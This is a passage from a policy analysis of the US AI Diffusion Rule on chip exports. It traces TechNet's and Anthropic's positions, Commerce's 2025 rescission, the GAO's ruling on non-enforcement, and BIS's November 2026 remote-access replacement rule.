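TechNet gave no argument for removing the distinction between open and closed models. Removing it by controlling neither kind would have let the owner of a very capable closed model send its weights to a buyer in the middle tier without a licence under this rule. Controlling both kinds would have made the rule far more intrusive than the version TechNet was criticising. Publishing weights online makes them available in every country at once, so a licence requirement for open models would in practice have given BIS a veto over the release of the most advanced ones.

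CSIS, however, thought the exemption for published weights gave middle-tier countries an incentive to choose open models, a field in which it considered China the most prolific contributor. A developer could also avoid a control meant to keep weights out of Chinese hands by publishing them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a general argument against barriers to the spread of American models in its comment to BIS. It argued that developers learn from how people use their models, so losing users leaves them with less data for research. Developers also need worldwide revenue to recover their investment, and Cato said companies had pledged to invest $1 trillion over four years. If Cato is right, a control on weights weakens the industry whose lead it is supposed to protect.

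Cato's argument assumes that limiting access to a model's weights also limits its use, but customers can largely use closed models without access to the weights. The rule did not restrict use over the internet, which brings in both data and revenue. The argument applies better to customers who insist on running a model on their own machines, and to the chip caps, which could have left too little computing power nearby to serve a growing market.

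### Anthropic's defence of the rule

Anthropic gave the fullest defence of the rule from industry, telling BIS on 29 April 2025 that it "strongly supports" the rule and wanted the administration to keep and strengthen it. TechNet has announced Anthropic as a member, though the company may have joined after TechNet took its position.

AI models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more computation and data, so Anthropic argued that a country with fewer good chips was likely to fall behind. It cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that American developers had been increasing the computation they use for training about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers about threefold. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint. Anthropic argued that the disadvantage would compound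 as American chips improved, and that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher.

The Epoch figures are consistent with the controls working but do not prove it. Anthropic itself says the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, but BIS did not restrict advanced AI chips until October 2022.

Anthropic proposed three main changes:

- Countries with strong security and export controls could move up a tier or obtain more chips. Those at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. They would align their export controls with US ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
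- BIS would lower the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s, an order worth about $40 million, because smugglers could exploit it.
- BIS would get more money and staff for enforcement.

It also asked the administration not to pause the rule while making changes, since any delay would give Chinese companies more time to stockpile.

Anthropic had a commercial interest too. It buys computing power and does not sell chips, and it complained that tight supply was holding back American developers. Limits on foreign purchases would have left more chips for companies like Anthropic, while chipmakers would have lost customers.

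TechNet and Anthropic both wanted more resources for BIS and better access for countries that signed security agreements. They disagreed most about the caps and about small orders, where TechNet had welcomed the flexibility that Anthropic wanted to reduce. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) took a position between them, recommending cap-like limits for countries that could overtake the United States, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and easy access to small quantities elsewhere. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that overly complex rules could harm legitimate trade, and made recommendations for a "strong, streamlined successor" to the rule.

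## What became of the rule, and what TechNet said next

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. TechNet had asked only for a review. But Commerce did not repeal the rule until November 2026. For those eighteen months the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, while BIS declined to enforce it.

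### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce promised a replacement rule and a regulation to formalise the rescission, but gave no date for either.

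TechNet and most of the industry had also complained about the rule's effect on innovation and its regulatory burdens. Commerce's diplomatic complaint partly overlaps with TechNet's objection that the rule favoured too few governments, though TechNet was more concerned about lost markets and gaps in enforcement. Commerce did not repeat TechNet's main argument, that the country caps would send buyers to Chinese suppliers.

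BIS issued separate guidance warning companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the guidance relied on General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in goods made or shipped in breach of US export controls. BIS thought Chinese companies had probably made the chips with US technology and without the necessary licence. A buyer in Brazil or India could therefore have broken US law by using one. If buyers took that threat seriously, they had less reason to turn to Huawei. The Huawei-style sanctions TechNet had suggested in March would have been harsher.

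BIS also issued a policy statement on chips for training AI models, warning that such training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in arms-embargoed countries (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The statement relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted export if the exporter knows of a dangerous use (Reed Smith, 2025). In a third document, BIS advised companies on how to keep chips from being diverted. All this guidance depended heavily on what companies knew about their suppliers and customers, whereas the country caps would have applied regardless of the buyer's reputation.

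### A rule that was still law

When an agency stops enforcing a rule, the legal obligations stay in place and the agency can start enforcing them again. It has to issue another rule to remove them. Commerce blurred this difference in the two versions of its announcement. It said on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the Congressional Review Act applied to the announcement. That law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rules take effect. Congress then has a limited time to use a special procedure to strike a rule down.

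In decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO distinguished the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule from the instruction not to enforce it, and found that the rescission was not yet a final action. Commerce had told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the rescission process, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

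The GAO decided that the instruction, by contrast, was final and was itself a rule. Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments on it. It also met the legal definition of a rule because it was an agency's statement of future policy and applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered.

Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. It cited an earlier decision in which the GAO found that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally did not change anyone's underlying rights. The GAO replied that the prosecutors were applying existing law, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole system of licences and exceptions. Commerce had also said that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe the policy as an internal matter.

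This distinction is less clear than the GAO suggested. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, as the GAO itself said, so companies' formal obligations had not changed either. The GAO's strongest argument is that the policy was complete and open-ended. It had previously accepted a 12-month relaxation of penalties for missed student-loan payments, but those borrowers still owed the money and the penalties were due to return. Commerce gave no sign that it would ever enforce the rule.

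Under the decision, Commerce should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress before applying it. Congress could then have tried to overturn the policy, but it would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect but thought it added to the confusion. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies had to make their own judgements about risk.

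The confusion was serious for Chinese companies operating abroad. For the more powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these companies into its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it became unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might have been able to buy chips in 2025 that it could not have bought in 2024.

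On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that the older requirement still applied. By then the possible gap was a year old, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped through it. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. BIS could have avoided the problem by promptly repealing the AI Diffusion Rule and restoring the earlier text.

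### The replacement

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, made it easier to get a licence for some chips bound for China but left the AI Diffusion Rule in place. Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February, then withdrew it in March. BIS issued a new interim final rule in November, and it took effect on the 19th.

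The new rule mainly concerns remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad, and this remained possible because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

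Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Dividing by the H100's score gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs chips that communicate quickly, but more practical for running many copies of a finished model.

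BIS anticipated some ways around the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and the control also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports.

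BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the middle tier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Sales to qualifying companies with American parents are exempt, but the exporter must report them. For local companies, the new terms are stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule in one respect, because BIS has removed the small-order exception that would have let a Malaysian company buy about 1,700 H100s a year.

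The November rule also settled the AI Diffusion Rule's legal status. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, listed the provisions that BIS removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement and the country caps;
- the licence exceptions for the 18 allies and for small orders;
- the limits on validated end users;
- the control on model weights.

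Gayed wrote that BIS had rescinded the entire rule, but Morrison Foerster identified two parts that survive: the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of that reach, a shipment from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia can still fall under the new controls.

As of December 2026, most of the AI Diffusion Rule is no longer in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS did not mention the repeal in its press release about the new rule. It also issued the new rule without prior consultation, a practice TechNet had complained about in 2024. Comments on the new rule are due by 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

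### How TechNet's proposals fared

TechNet got much of what it had proposed to Lutnick in March 2025, but several provisions it wanted to keep disappeared along with those it disliked.

| TechNet's position in March 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use targeted controls, not broad restrictions | BIS repealed the worldwide licence requirement and added controls on five countries and on data centres with Chinese customers |
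| Avoid "arbitrary computing power thresholds" | The country caps are gone, but the remote-access control has a new threshold |
| Give countries more computing power for stronger security agreements | The United States made such a deal with the UAE |
| Remove the distinction between open and closed models | BIS repealed the control on model weights altogether |
| Keep the exception for the 18 allies | BIS repealed it, along with the requirement that made it necessary |
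| Keep the manufacturing exception | BIS kept it |
| Keep the flexibility on small purchases | BIS repealed the small-order exception, which most middle-tier countries no longer need |
| Consider Huawei-style sanctions | BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips |

The results were mixed for the six countries TechNet had named as able to invest outside US influence. India, Israel and Iceland no longer face a cap. Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed licences before the AI Diffusion Rule and still do. Brazil did not need one before 2025 but is now among the five countries BIS has singled out.

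The agreement with the UAE is the clearest example of the kind of deal TechNet wanted. On 15 May 2025, two days after Commerce announced the rescission, the two governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Commerce said the UAE would align its national security rules with those of the United States and protect American technology from diversion. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The rule would have capped the country at about 50,000 H100s over three years, not counting chips for validated end users.

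The agreement does not show that similar deals would have worked elsewhere without the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States could bargain with the UAE because exports of advanced chips there already required licences. Exports to India did not, so once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, Washington had much less to offer India in return for security commitments.

### TechNet's later statements

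No TechNet statement on the May 2025 announcement has come to light. Its next relevant comment came on 27 October 2025, in a response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was looking for federal rules that held back AI. In a short section on export controls, TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticised a BIS interim final rule on exports of "frontier models", the most advanced AI models.

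TechNet called a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule "an important national security safeguard" but said it was too broad and asked BIS to refine it. TechNet did not name the AI Diffusion Rule, but its description fits that rule better than any other BIS rule. If TechNet did mean that rule, its description was partly wrong. It said the rule covered open-source models, but BIS had applied the control only to closed-weight ones. It also said the definition relied partly on the number of parameters, but the threshold was the amount of computation used in training.

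More surprisingly, TechNet did not mention that Commerce had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule five months earlier and planned to repeal it. TechNet was apparently still asking for changes to the rule, as it had in March, though this made less sense once the administration had promised to abolish it.

Some of TechNet's preferences had also changed. In March it had praised controls based on a chip's destination instead of its use, and had objected to computing thresholds. In October it wanted BIS to consider the end use, the user's intentions and "compute capacity". This may be because the earlier letter was mostly about chips and the later comment about models, but TechNet did not give a reason.

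By 2026 TechNet was paying more attention to Congress. Its *2026 Federal Policy Principles* (2026) opposed requirements for backdoors or licensing keys in advanced AI chips, which could let someone other than the owner control a chip's use. It also opposed a "right of first refusal", under which chipmakers would have to offer chips to American customers before selling them to certain foreign buyers. TechNet had asked in 2025 for better ways to monitor the flow of chips, but it evidently did not want the government to do this by mandating access to the hardware.

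TechNet also asked lawmakers not to put technical limits for chip sales into statute, because the technology changes so quickly. This objection is narrower than its earlier complaint about thresholds. BIS can update a number in a regulation fairly easily, but Congress would have to pass another law to change one in a statute.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to vote on several export-control bills. Linda Moore, TechNet's president, urged lawmakers to keep controls "targeted, effective, and aligned with our allies". TechNet was concerned that some of the bills did not meet this standard, but Moore did not name them in her statement. Her wording was close to that of TechNet's March 2025 letter, even though the AI Diffusion Rule was no longer the main concern.

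### How much influence did TechNet have?

The timing is some evidence that TechNet influenced Commerce. The department announced the rescission less than eight weeks after TechNet wrote to Lutnick, and both thought the rule would harm American innovation. But companies had to comply from 15 May, so Commerce had good reason to act by then even without TechNet's letter. Complaints that regulation is burdensome and harms innovation are also too common to trace to one trade association.

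Commerce promised to repeal and replace the rule, which was closer to what the seven Republican senators had requested in April than to the changes TechNet had sought. TechNet may still have helped indirectly by spreading the argument about China that the senators used, but Oracle, Nvidia and other trade associations had been making similar arguments for months.

US partners and allies had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and Commerce cited damage to foreign relations as one of its reasons for rescinding the rule. The change of president probably mattered more than any of this lobbying. Kessler presented the decision as a rejection of the Biden administration's approach to AI, and President Trump had ordered a review of Biden's AI policies within days of taking office, two months before TechNet's letter.

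There is even less reason to credit TechNet with the November 2026 rule. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, whereas TechNet had addressed its letter to Commerce. The rule also followed reports that some chips from $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal at Nvidia.

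John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP, a prominent supporter of the original rule, also welcomed the new remote-access rule, calling it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).
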